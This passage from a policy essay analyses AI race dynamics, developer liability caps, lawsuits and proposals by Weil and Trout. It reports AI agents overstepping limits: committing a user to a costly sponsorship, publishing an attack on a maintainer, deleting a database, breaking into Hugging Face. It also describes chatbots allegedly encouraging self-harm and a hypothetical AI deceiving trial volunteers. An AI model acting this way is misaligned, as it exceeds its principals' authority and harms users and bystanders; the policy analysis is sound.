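In Gan's model, the contest would also end if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and all would share the danger that each one's research added, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them.

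### Fewer labs, or richer ones

A government could also weaken the contest by limiting the number of labs. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Each additional lab gives the others another rival to take the prize from and reduces each lab's share of the total loss.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. When they divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, the firms spend more of it on speed and less on safety. They also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work. The researchers suggest both limiting the number of firms and supporting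 those that remain, and they see merit in a cautious public AI project.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) show in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that support can backfire. In their model, firms buy compute and divide it between performance, which improves their chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of a disaster that harms all of them. A small discount on compute for one firm can make a disaster more likely, because the firm may use the extra compute for performance. A very large discount can bring the risk close to zero, because the firm then has so little competition that it can concentrate on safety.

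Jensen and colleagues find many cases in which the discount should go to the firm with less to lose from a disaster. If that firm falls behind, it cuts corners to catch up, whereas the more careful firm gives up less safety under pressure. They tested these claims by solving the model at many settings but did not prove them, and the best choice changes with how hard it is to keep a more capable AI safe. A government would therefore have trouble knowing whether its subsidy would help.

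### One careful lab, or a rule for all

If liability and prize-sharing are hard to enforce, a lab could slow down and hope that others follow. UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when a firm credibly commits to going slowly, its rivals slow down too. Labs in Gan's model also respond, but not by much.

| Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe if one lab adopts this limit | Chance if all three adopt it |
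|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

When one lab in the model slows almost to a halt, the other two cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. They have slightly less to gain from extending their lead, but they are still racing each other. The lab that slows down gives up most of its chance at the prize and achieves 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. In some versions of the model with a smaller prize, rivals speed up when one lab slows down a little.

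A voluntary promise by all three labs to slow down would not hold either. At the common pace, another month of delay lowers the hazard by only 0.25 percent, but each lab would require a reduction of 8.3 percent to accept the delay. Each would therefore gain by speeding up again.

In Gan's model, labs choose their speed once and cannot react to each other, which may make restraint look weaker than it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time, and the threat of a future race can keep both slow now. A lab that visibly slows down, and says it will speed up again if its rivals don't follow, might therefore achieve more than Gan's table suggests. This works only if the shared danger is great enough and rivals can see what the lab is doing.

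A binding rule has to limit speed as well as require safety work. In Gan's model, if every lab must spend 25 percent of its compute on safety but can choose how to use the rest, the labs put the other 75 percent into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54 percent.

The AI Futures Project proposes rules that would do both. Under one option, US companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish. Auditors inside the companies would check the figures. That leaves 5 percent for capability research. In Gan's model, a common limit of 5 percent extends the 18 months to about 33 and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent, even without the extra safety research.

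Companies might welcome such a rule. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that AI firms may call for regulation both out of public spirit and because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. But a company that supports a rule to relieve that pressure would want it only as strict as its own losses justify. A government that also counts outsiders' losses may have to set a stricter limit than any of the companies would choose.

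## When customers carry the loss, does the market demand safety?

If customers can see which product is safer and will pay more for it, as in Shavell's model, developers have reason to invest in reliability without being forced to. This argument is fairly good for errors in business software and much weaker for consumer products. When the harm falls on people other than the customer, the argument works only if someone first holds the customer responsible for it.

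### What fewer errors are worth to a buyer

In a hypothetical example, a thousand firms each expect to lose $300,000 a year to errors by the same AI model. Halving the errors would save each firm $150,000 a year, so the developer could charge them up to $150 million a year more in total. It would profit from halving the errors even if that cost $100 million a year.

But if two-thirds of the losses fell on the firms' own clients, and those clients never claimed compensation, each firm would save only $50,000. The developer could charge at most $50 million more, so it would leave the errors in place even though they did as much damage as before.

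Buyers must also be able to judge the risk. Steep warns in *Unlimited Liability* that a model's error rate in controlled conditions differs from its error rate with a company's real data and users, and that most companies do not measure the latter. Developers can also update a model without notice, which makes a buyer's earlier tests less useful. Rare failures are the hardest to judge. A bank that runs 10,000 test tasks can expect to see about 100 cases of an error that occurs in 1 percent of tasks. It will almost certainly not see an error that occurs once in a million tasks, even if that error would wipe its records.

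Finally, buyers need some bargaining power, or at least a safer product to switch to. A large bank may be able to negotiate its own contract, but a small firm usually has to accept standard terms. The small firm still benefits if bigger customers push the developer to improve a model they all use.

Two cases in *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) show how differently these conditions can apply to AI agents. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In the second case, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had written and published a personal attack on him after the project rejected its code. Heyneman was a customer and could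 respond to his loss by no longer using the agent, but the maintainer did not have that option because he had never been its customer.

| Failure | Can the buyer judge the risk? | Can the buyer bargain? | Who is harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent errors in a bank's internal reports | Mostly, by testing | Yes | Mainly the bank |
| An agent deletes a startup's database | Poorly, because it is rare | Very little | The startup and its clients |
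| An agent agrees to a sponsorship its user cannot afford | Poorly | No | The user |
| An agent publishes an attack on a stranger | Poorly | No | The stranger |
| Users make fake sexualised images | Yes | They have no wish to | The people shown |

In the last case, customer demand makes the problem worse. Some users want a model that produces such images, and a developer that blocks the images may lose those users to a rival.

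### What developers promise their customers

AI developers' standard contracts promise customers very little compensation for errors, though we might expect them to promise it if customers could bargain for protection. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit either side's liability, as far as the law allows, to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, even for negligence and strict product liability. The terms also exclude indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue and data. A firm that paid $100,000 in the past year and lost $2 million to an error could recover at most 5 percent of its loss, and possibly nothing.

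OpenAI has a similar limit for businesses. Its agreement dated January 1, 2026 caps liability at 12 months' payments, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* from ConductAtlas, an archive that tracks companies' contracts. The wording quoted in ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) excludes gross negligence and wilful misconduct from the cap.

Individuals can recover even less. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cap the company's total liability at the larger of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Someone paying $20 a month could get at most $240. Users also accept that they rely on the output at their "sole risk". Consumer law in some places overrides such limits, and OpenAI has separate terms for Europe.

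OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for supervising agents and for what agents do on their behalf. A user in Heyneman's position would have trouble blaming OpenAI under these terms.

Developers accept far more liability for copyright claims. Anthropic indemnifies its business customers, meaning that it will defend them and pay the damages if they are sued for infringing intellectual property through authorised use of Claude. The 12-month cap does not apply. OpenAI offers its business customers a comparable indemnity, unless they knew or should have known that the output was infringing, or ignored its safety features. Google Cloud covers intellectual property claims about both its models' output and their training data. Microsoft protects paying customers against copyright claims over output from its AI tools, but Steep points out that this does not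 cover errors in financial analysis, legal research or medical guidance.

| Contract | Most that a customer can normally recover for an error | Indemnity for intellectual property claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | Fees from the previous 12 months | Yes, without the cap |
| OpenAI, business | Payments from the previous 12 months | Yes, without the cap |
| OpenAI, individuals | The larger of $100 and 12 months' payments | No |

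One explanation for the difference is that customers can check a calculation or test a piece of code but cannot inspect a developer's training data, so it makes sense for the developer to carry the copyright risk. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) suggests that Microsoft's promise can attract customers and also commit the company to avoiding infringement, since it will have to pay if it does not. A developer confident in its model's accuracy could make the same kind of promise about errors, but the standard terms of Anthropic and OpenAI do not include one.

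Steep argues that buyers of other software for important decisions would find this division of risk unacceptable. But clauses limiting liability are common outside AI. ConductAtlas found them at 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks, including the retailer Target. Many of those platforms do nothing as risky as medical guidance, so the comparison shows only that AI companies did not invent the practice.

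A liability cap leaves the loss with customers, which gives them more reason to look for a reliable model, so the cap does not by itself defeat the argument that the market will demand safety. But it also removes most of the developer's direct financial stake in preventing errors. The developer's incentive then depends on whether customers can tell which models are more reliable and will pay more for them.

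### Why the deployer usually answers first

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada did not allow such claims after travel, and it refused to refund the difference.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline had argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. According to Yao, a later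 California law prevents companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from escaping liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

The deployer is usually the easiest party to hold responsible. Moffatt had a contract with the airline and had relied on its website. The airline had chosen to use a chatbot and could have tested it against its own fare policy. A passenger may not know which company made the underlying model, and would find it much harder to prove what that company had done wrong. Professionals who use AI are similarly easy to hold responsible. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the court held them responsible because checking their sources was their job.

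Moffatt had only bought a plane ticket, so this began as an external loss. The tribunal moved the loss to Air Canada, which was the AI system's customer and now had a reason to demand a more accurate chatbot. Holding deployers liable can therefore extend the market argument to losses suffered by people who never bought an AI product.

As with the break-ins, the strength of the effect depends on the claims people bring. Few people will go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, and someone wrongly rejected for a job by an AI system may never find out why.

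Deployers also cannot easily pass the loss to the developer. They can usually recover only 12 months' fees, and sometimes they have to indemnify the developer instead. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement required customers to cover third-party claims against OpenAI over the customers' own applications, and the 12-month cap did not apply to that obligation. In October 2026, Google Cloud extended its customers' duty to indemnify it to include breaches involving AI agents, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*.

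This may work well if the deployer is an airline. But a startup that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model could easily have too little money to pay a court judgment. Its victims could still sue the developer, because they never agreed to the liability cap. If the startup has promised to indemnify the developer, though, the startup is supposed to bear the final cost, up to what it can pay.

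### Who improves the AI, and who checks it?

Making the deployer liable encourages it to check an AI system's work, while making the developer liable encourages it to improve the system. De Chiara and colleagues show in their model that it can be hard to get both.

In one application of the model, an architect must choose between a safe design and a bold one. The safe design earns nothing extra. The bold one earns the architect 4, but there is a 30 percent chance that it is flawed. If it is, it causes 20 of harm to other people and the architect loses 4 in reputation.

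The architect can buy an AI system that recommends for or against the bold design. If the system works reliably, its advice is correct. If it hallucinates, producing plausible but unfounded output, its advice is no better than a coin toss. The system's accuracy is the probability that it does not hallucinate. The architect can also pay 0.2 for a check that catches 80 percent of hallucinations.

The developer can spend money to raise accuracy above a publicly known starting level. In the main version of the model, the architect cannot see how much the developer has spent. The table applies De Chiara and colleagues' formulas to these figures, which they use in an illustration.

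| Starting accuracy | Who is liable | Final accuracy | Does the architect check? | Chance of harm | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Architect | 50% | Yes | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 50% | Architect, who can see the final accuracy | 64% | Yes | 1.1% | 1.33 |
| 50% | Developer | 63% | No | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 90% | Architect | 90% | No | 1.5% | 2.36 |
| 90% | Developer | 98% | No | 0.25% | 2.60 |

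If the architect is liable but cannot see improvements in accuracy, the developer does not make any, because it would bear the cost and could not charge more. When the architect can see the accuracy, the developer raises it from 50 to 64 percent because the architect will pay for the improvement. The market argument is strongest in this second case, where the market produces the best possible outcome in the model without making the developer liable.

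Making the developer liable also raises accuracy, to 63 percent, but the architect then has little to lose from bad advice and stops checking it. The chance of harm is more than three times as high as when the architect is liable and the developer does nothing.

At a starting accuracy of 90 percent, the advice is good enough that the architect would not check it under either rule. Making the developer liable then improves accuracy somewhat without reducing checking. With these figures, developer liability becomes the better rule once the starting accuracy passes about 65 percent. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as the technology improves.

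The architect behaves the same way if all the harm falls on the architect's own business rather than on others. De Chiara and colleagues note that making the architect liable is then unnecessary, because the architect already takes the loss into account. If the harm falls on outsiders and neither party is liable, the architect does not check and the developer does not improve the system. With a starting accuracy of 50 percent, the chance of harm is then 7.5 percent.

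Concern for reputation can partly substitute for liability. If the architect's reputational loss from a flawed design were 20 instead of 4, the architect would check the advice even if the developer paid all the damages. At a starting accuracy of 50 percent, the chance of harm would fall from 5.5 to about 1.4 percent. But the developer would raise accuracy to only 53 percent, instead of 63, because the architect would catch most of the errors the developer would otherwise pay for. For the same reason, a system can end up less accurate when the professionals using it get better at checking.

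People who fear for their reputation may also avoid AI that would help them. An architect who is not liable may expect that they won't bother to check an AI system's advice, and so may avoid the system. Liability would give the architect a reason to check, which could make the system worth using.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule that makes the developer liable only if the architect has checked the advice. This rule encourages checking, but sometimes too much, because the architect may check merely to shift liability to the developer. Current contracts make customers responsible for checking but don't increase the developer's liability when they do. Anthropic, for example, makes customers responsible for deciding whether output is suitable and whether a human should review it, but a customer that reviews everything faces the same 12-month cap.

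The finding that developers will not pay for improvements that buyers cannot see is probably too pessimistic. The model has one developer making one sale, so the developer cannot build a reputation for accuracy or lose customers to a rival. Real customers can compare published test results, and they can renew or cancel a contract after months of experience. They learn most about frequent errors this way, so the model's assumption that buyers cannot see the improvement is realistic for a failure that happens once in a million tasks.

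### What safety research do companies publish?

If customer demand drives investment in safety, we would expect companies to work more on failures that customers notice than on failures that hurt people who aren't customers. Two surveys of published research are relevant to this prediction, but neither sorts papers by who would be harmed.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by approach and judged how much incentive companies had to pursue each one. Three approaches had few or no papers, and they did not expect the incentive to pursue them to grow much: deliberately training models to misbehave to study them, researching how multiple AI systems interact, and designing systems to be safe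 from the start.

All three could protect outsiders in ways a customer might never notice, so the result fits the prediction. But the result rests partly on the researchers' own judgement about incentives. Anthropic has also since published several studies of models it trained to misbehave, even though customers had no obvious reason to pay for the research.

A larger survey fits the prediction less well. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six universities, using 1,178 safety and reliability papers from a set of 9,439 on generative AI. It found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. The neglected topics included hallucinations and risks in healthcare and finance, all of which business customers have good reason to care about.

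Published papers are a poor guide to spending, however. A company that finds a cheap way to reduce hallucinations may keep it secret to stay ahead of its rivals, but it has less reason to hide a method that mainly protects the public. Counting papers could therefore overstate the share of their budgets that companies spend on protecting the public. Much of the work also serves both customers and the public. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful to customers and can make it less likely to harm anyone else. Figures for the staff and computing power devoted to preventing each type of failure would be a much better test of what customers' money buys.

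## How far does the law make developers pay for harm to outsiders?

People who never bought an AI product depend mainly on the law for protection. In the United States, an outsider can already sue a developer, but usually has to prove that the developer was careless or that its design was defective. In the European Union, some of this will be easier to prove for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under either system, victims can't collect more than the developer has. Weil and the researcher Cristian Trout have each proposed a way around that limit.

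### What a victim has to prove in the United States

Tort law lets people claim compensation for wrongs other than breach of contract. Developers face few binding rules in advance, so Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects tort law to be the main way the law governs them until that changes. State courts developed most of tort law, so the same claim can succeed in one state and fail in another. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024), concludes that developers face a considerable risk of liability, especially if they neglect the industry's leading safety practices. It is uncertain how courts will apply old doctrines to them.

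In a negligence claim, the victim has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused a harm the law compensates.

Strangers injured by a company's own conduct rarely have trouble showing that it owed them a duty of care. But US courts usually refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses caused by carelessness. For this reason, the car rental firms that lost their bookings when an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database would probably fail if they sued the agent's developer, even with good evidence that the developer had been careless.

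Carelessness is harder to prove. Weil imagines that OpenAI runs all the standard tests on a model before release, and someone then bypasses the model's safeguards and uses it for a huge internet scam. He thinks OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

The victim must also show that the harm would not have happened without the carelessness, and that it was a sufficiently foreseeable result. Foreseeability is hard to apply to AI because, as Yao points out, a developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce or which steps an agent will take. Some scholars answer that courts can judge foreseeability more generally, since developers know that models sometimes go wrong even if nobody can predict how. Yao accepts that this argument helps to establish a duty, but not that it settles how a court should divide the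 blame between developer and user.

A claim against a developer is weakest when someone else deliberately used its AI to do harm, because courts often treat a crime as breaking the chain of causation. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow whose husband died in the attack has told the court that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). What OpenAI could have known may matter a great deal, because a chatbot's developer may have the whole conversation on its servers, unlike a shop that sells a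 kitchen knife without learning the buyer's plans.

Victims, including bystanders who never bought the product, can also sue under product liability law. They must show that a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings caused the harm. This is a form of strict liability, but in many states someone who challenges a design must show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, so the court weighs much the same evidence as in a negligence case.

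Outsiders can sue under product liability law only if the AI counts as a product. Haykel (2025) reports in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that US courts have typically treated standalone software as a service. No law exempts software from liability, as *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes, but attempts to pass laws making its developers generally liable have mostly failed.

Liability for software inside a physical product has developed differently. Haykel describes *Benavides v. Tesla*, from August 2025, as the first case in which a US jury held a carmaker liable for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. The car killed a woman standing by the road after its driver looked away to find his phone. The jury held Tesla one-third responsible and awarded $243 million against it. So an outsider can win against a developer even when a careless user was mostly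 to blame, at least when the software is part of a car.

### The chatbot-death suits

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had used Character.AI's companion chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her claim that the chatbot was defectively designed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) notes that the judge rejected the companies' blanket argument about software. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

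In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and several similar suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). No court or jury therefore decided whether the design was defective or whether it caused the death, and other courts need not follow the ruling that the app was a product.

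*Raine v. OpenAI* may resolve more of this question. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued in San Francisco in August 2025. OpenAI answered that the boy had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the suit among those it grouped as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. The group began with 12 suits, which the judge paused until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In October, lawyers filed four more suits that they expected to join the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of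 Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

Most of these people used the chatbot themselves, so they were harmed as customers, but one pair of cases also involves an outsider. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A suit in state court concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal suit concerns whether it contributed to his. Both include claims of negligence and strict liability. In April 2026 a federal judge declined to halt the federal suit while the state one went ahead (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). OpenAI's terms of use limit what users can recover, but they should not limit recovery for Adams's side if she never accepted them. However, her side has to explain why OpenAI should be liable for a killing by someone else.

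Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix, is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. To show that a company deceived the public, a state can focus on what the company knew and what it told people, instead of proving what caused a particular person's death. The states also raise the danger of rogue agents and cite OpenAI's own account of how its models broke into Hugging Face. Iowa has added a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. If that claim succeeds, a developer might have to pay for endangering outsiders even if none of them sued, though the money could go to the state.

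### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Products that reached the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 rules.

Victims can claim against the manufacturer of the finished product and the manufacturer of a defective component, such as an AI model that another company built into its app. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. When several companies are liable, the victim can demand the full amount from any of them. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for harm caused by the software's defects.

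Only people can claim under the directive, not companies. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data, but not property used only for work or data used for work. PocketOS could therefore recover nothing, and the law professor whose syllabus Claude deleted probably couldn't either. A woman who became clinically depressed after strangers made fake sexualised images of her might have a claim, but humiliation alone would not be enough.

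The victim has to prove a defect, a loss and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and courts must take into account its ability to keep learning after release. Several rules make the proof easier:

- A victim with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect.
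- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company must then disprove it.

Under the directive, a company can't reduce what it owes because someone else's act contributed to the harm. This would help the victims of an attack planned with a chatbot if they could first show that the chatbot was defective. That may be difficult, because the directive's preamble states that information is not a product. Courts will have to decide whether dangerous advice from a chatbot is a flaw in the software or merely information, a distinction close to the one the judge drew in *Garcia*.

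The directive also exempts a company from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under the company's control, unless the country concerned has removed this defence. The exemption is narrow for most products, but AI developers often release models whose behaviour nobody fully understands, so they may be able to use it for some of the most serious failures.

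In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, including claims over discrimination, which the product rules do not cover. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but a court could then have presumed that the fault caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) takes both the proposal and the product rules as signs that lawmakers recognise how hard it is for victims to get evidence. Without the directive, someone whom an AI system unfairly rejects for a job has to rely on national law and European rules on discrimination and data.

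### Weil's proposal: make small accidents pay for large ones

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would change American law in two ways.

Weil's first proposed change is to hold developers strictly liable for harm caused by advanced AI, whether or not the victim can prove a defect. He thinks courts could treat training and deploying unpredictable AI systems as an unusually dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite, or state legislatures could require them to.

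Weil's other proposed change concerns disasters so large that no court could collect the damages. He would instead charge the developer for the risk when a smaller, related accident happens. In his example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives people into taking part, and some fall ill. The harm is modest, but a system that deceives people to reach its goal could have done something far worse. Weil would let the patients collect punitive damages, on top of compensation, to reflect that larger danger.

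Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the amount due to a particular plaintiff:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm the developer could expect its model to cause. *E*ₚ measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of disaster. It is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if they cut the risk of disaster by only 10 percent. *E*ₐ is the average of this measure over all compensable harms.

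Suppose a developer can pay at most $50 billion, including insurance. Releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, so the expected cost, *N*, is $1 billion. Under strict liability alone, the developer would count only a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $50 billion, an expected loss of $5 million.

The same model also has a 10 percent chance of deceiving patients in a drug trial and causing $20 million of harm. If that is the only compensable harm it could cause, *C*ₜ is $2 million and the two *E* terms cancel. If the harm occurs, the patients lose $20 million, ten times the expected amount, so the punitive damages are ten times *N*, or $10 billion. A 10 percent chance of paying $10 billion costs the developer $1 billion on average, which equals the expected harm from the disaster.

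Weil's rule gives the developer a reason to prevent the disaster. A hypothetical precaution might cost $300 million and halve the risk of disaster but do nothing for the patients. Under ordinary strict liability, it would save the developer $2.5 million, so the developer wouldn't take it. Under Weil's rule, it would halve the expected punitive damages and save $500 million.

Weil suggests at one point that *C*ₜ could be the compensable harm the system has actually done. In the example, this would cut the award to $1 billion and the developer's expected payment to $100 million, so a court would have to use the figure expected before the release. The *E* terms matter when a model causes several kinds of harm. If half of the expected compensable harm came from deceiving patients, with a score of 1, and half from ordinary software errors, with a score of 0.2, the deception would account for five-sixths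 of the expected punitive damages.

Weil acknowledges that the scheme depends on small accidents being much more common than disasters. With 1,000 "warning shots" for every disaster, he writes, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the most a developer could pay. With only ten, punitive damages would probably not deter the worst risks. The table shows this for the developer with $50 billion.

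| Chance of the smaller accident | Accidents per disaster | Punitive damages under the formula | What the developer can pay | Expected payment (the target is $1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | 100 | $100 billion | $50 billion | $500 million |
| 0.1% | 10 | $1 trillion | $50 billion | $50 million |

In the middle row, the developer has no reason to spend money on a precaution that halves the risk of disaster. The precaution would cut the award from $100 billion to $50 billion, but the developer would have paid only $50 billion anyway, so it would save nothing.

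Developers could also reduce their punitive damages by preventing the smaller accidents without making a disaster less likely. Cutting the chance of the smaller accident from 10 to 1 percent in this way would save a developer $500 million in expected punitive damages, as much as halving the risk of disaster would. In a discussion below his *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil grants that developers might try this, and says it is why the formula should give heavy weight to how closely an injury is related to the disaster. That would concentrate the damages on the most closely related accidents, but a developer that prevented most of those would still pay less.

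The formula is even harder to apply to extinction. Weil would charge a developer that creates a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction a millionth of the value of everything lost. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million and ignore future generations, the charge is $80 billion. If the developer had to pay it all through a single case, the damages would be $80 billion divided by the probability of that case arising. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover them only if that probability were at least 61 percent.

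American courts would also struggle to adopt the scheme on their own. They award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The award in the example is 500 times the patients' actual loss, but the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution allows few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation. Weil therefore expects the change to come from legislation, which could also give developers notice before the first accident.

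### Trout's alternative: a limited liability that only the developer bears

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) makes four objections to Weil's punitive damages. The damages may be unconstitutional, smaller accidents suitable for imposing them may be hard to find, and courts' estimates of the larger danger would be erratic. Developers would also learn so little from the damages about which precautions to take that they might prefer to invest in good lawyers.

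Weil replies to the point about estimates that a jury needs only to choose a figure that a reasonable person could have reached before the release. Experts could help by testing whether the model can cause a given disaster and how likely it would be to try. But his formula requires a jury to reconstruct, years later, the same estimate he considers too hard to make for a tax. The jury's task is easier in one respect, because the accident suggests which dangers to examine. It may also be harder to do fairly, since Weil says the jury must not let the accident raise its estimate.

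In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes making developers strictly liable to third parties for accidents that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Developers could still argue that the claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it, but they would lose most other defences.

Only the developer would be liable. Trout argues that the developer can usually prevent such accidents most cheaply, and that customers can do less to prevent them as AI systems become more autonomous. Having a single liable party also leaves less to litigate. But deployers would have less reason to check what an AI system does. De Chiara and colleagues found this problem when they made the developer liable for advice that its customer could have checked.

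Trout would also cap the liability and require developers to insure it, since insurance would be too expensive without a cap. A cap well above a developer's assets should not encourage carelessness, because those assets already limit what the developer can pay, and the insurance would make more money available to victims.

Trout doubts that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it only to make them do less. Weil wants developers to do less when a release is not worth the risk. With a $200 billion cap, the developer in the example would count $20 million of the $1 billion in expected harm, which is four times as much as before but still only 2 percent. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes.

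For risks that no insurer could cover, Trout would have the government charge developers a fee for each large training run. The government would estimate the risk by regularly surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, it would reward answers that proved more common than the respondents had predicted. Developers would still want to understate the danger, so the government could ignore a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee.

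If the experts got the example right, the developer would owe $1 billion before training, even if no warning shot ever occurred. But the developer would pay less for a safer training run only if the fee depended on its precautions as well as the amount of computing power. The fees that nuclear plants paid the US government depended only on a plant's maximum output, and Trout criticises them for not rewarding safety.

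Another way to deal with developers that cannot pay for all the harm they cause is to make their rivals pay the rest. Under the "shared residual liability" described on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the firm at fault would pay first and the other firms would share what it could not pay. Each firm would then have a reason to watch the others and share safety techniques, because it might have to pay for their failures. But five developers with $50 billion each could pay only $250 billion, or 2.5 percent of a $10 trillion disaster. A developer would also have to pay for a rival's disaster however careful it had been itself, so this added liability would give it no reason to slow down unless doing so also slowed the rival.

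### Would liability chill innovation?

Critics of strict liability worry that it would stop companies from developing useful AI. Weil answers that a developer whose product does more good than harm can pay for the harm and still make money. This holds only if the developer receives enough of the benefit as income to pay for the harm.

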